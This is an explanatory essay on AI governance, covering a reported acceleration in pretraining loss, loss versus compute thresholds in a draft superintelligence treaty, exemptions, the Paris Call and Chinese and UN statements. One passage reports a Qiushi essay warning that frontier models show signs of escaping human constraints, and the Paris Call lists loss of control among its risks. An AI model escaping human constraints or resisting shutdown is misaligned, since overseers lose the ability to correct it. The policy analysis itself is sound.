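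OpenAI's recent models provide new evidence about sudden progress. OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

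These figures are for log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when it predicts the next token. If the figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year.

The chart in the METR analysis plots loss against release dates, so on its own it can't separate better methods from larger training runs. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it already had. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

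A compute limit would have prevented whatever part of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, but limits on research would have been needed to prevent the rest. Even gw's explanation is awkward for regulators, because it means two years of improvements can appear suddenly in one model. An official who set thresholds by watching released models would have seen little change in loss for years and then a rapid fall.

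### Limiting loss instead

Pachocki proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies could agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit would cover a developer who reached the same loss with a tenth of the computing power.

But loss doesn't reflect the improvements developers make after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason. A limit on loss that allowed GPT-4 could therefore also have allowed the far more capable GPT-5.2.

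Scores also vary with the test text and with how a model divides words into tokens, so they are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI used its own code as the test text, which it would be unlikely to give to Chinese inspectors. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but thinks a full system of limits would have to make up for its weaknesses. Compute is a cruder measure of ability, but inspectors can estimate it from chips and electricity without seeing a company's code.

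### Harmless training and outdated thresholds

A limit on computing power can restrict harmless projects. A car company might need more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a self-driving system that could plan only a route. Under the draft, governments would presume that the company was trying to build superintelligence unless it had permission. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and might include a spellchecker, though training a spellchecker would take far less computing power than the limits allow.

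The draft treaty would let its technical body exempt activities that the body's director considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States or China could veto an exemption. Exemptions would make the rule less likely to restrict safe activities, but they would require someone to judge what a system could do before it exists, which the numerical limits were meant to make unnecessary.

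Mistakes could do great harm, because the treaty allows governments to sabotage or even bomb facilities working toward superintelligence. They would need credible evidence, could use only necessary and proportionate force, and would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first. Still, the presumption means they would not have to prove what the car company intended.

Because AI methods keep improving, the thresholds would also need frequent revision, as the US export controls of the 1990s did. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If the two countries argued for a year while methods improved at the average rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models as capable as those that needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier.

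One of the draft's assumptions may already be out of date. According to Scher and colleagues, it was not obvious in August 2025 that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. By November 2026, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's models to the use of AI in research and development. A company could now stay below every training limit while running thousands of copies of an existing model to invent better training methods.

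The treaty would restrict that research, but counting chips would not reveal it. Inspectors would have to find out what the models were working on, which could expose customers' private data and trade secrets. Scher and colleagues argued for acting early partly because they expected controls on running AI to be more invasive than controls on training it.

### The Paris Call, China and the United Nations

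MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, acknowledge that the American and Chinese governments were not worried enough in 2025 to accept it. Recent statements suggest that more governments now take the danger seriously, but they have not agreed on what to limit.

Governments and companies signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The declaration concerns "frontier models", a term it does not define, and lists loss of control among the risks. It does not mention superintelligence or set any limit on computing power or capability. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate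 to the risk".

The signatories also promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Japan and France could therefore apply different standards to the same model and both keep their promise. But the signatories plan a common framework for evaluating models and a shared way of classifying incidents, which might eventually produce common definitions.

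Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. A day after the meeting, Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States and China appear on neither list, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta also did not sign. The United Kingdom is on the Dutch government's list, but its ministers oppose Sobel's bill, which would require them to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

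China's official warnings about AI have become stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This is close to MIRI's reason for wanting a treaty, but the essay does not commit China to a limit on computing power.

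On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Two months earlier, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

Scher and colleagues suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust between governments. The Paris Call's plans to publish test results and share warnings about incidents resemble that first stage. But the draft treaty depends on American and Chinese inspectors jointly approving training runs, and neither country has signed the Paris Call.
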